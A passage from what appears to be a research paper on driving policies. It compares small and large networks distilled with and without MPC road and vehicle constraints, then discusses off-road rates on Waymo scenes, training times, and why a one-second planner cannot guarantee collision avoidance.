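| Small, MPC without road and vehicle constraints | 0.224 | 0.220 | 0.280 |
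| Small, MPC with constraints | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.261 |
| Large, original | 0.052 | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| Large, MPC without road and vehicle constraints | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.059 |
| Large, MPC with constraints | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.046 |

The two MPC versions went through the same kind of distillation, so the difference between them is a fair estimate of what the constraints add. The constraints helped the small network on all three sets of scenes. They made no difference to the large network on CARLA, where it already drove well. On the Waymo scenes, the constrained policies left the road 16% to 26% less often than the originals. But the constraints used exact map data, whereas a real car would have to detect the road edges or rely on a map that might be out of date.

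Distilling the large network took 2.0 to 3.3 hours on one GPU, at most 30% of the time needed to train the original. Distilling the small network took 2.8 to 4.7 hours, longer than the roughly one hour needed to train the original.

This planner cannot guarantee that the car avoids collisions, because all its road and vehicle constraints have slack and it plans only one second ahead. With its braking limit of 4 m/s², a car can stop within that time only from 4 m/s or less. Training with the constraints produced a policy that drives better within them, but a guarantee would still require a separate shield between the planner and the car.
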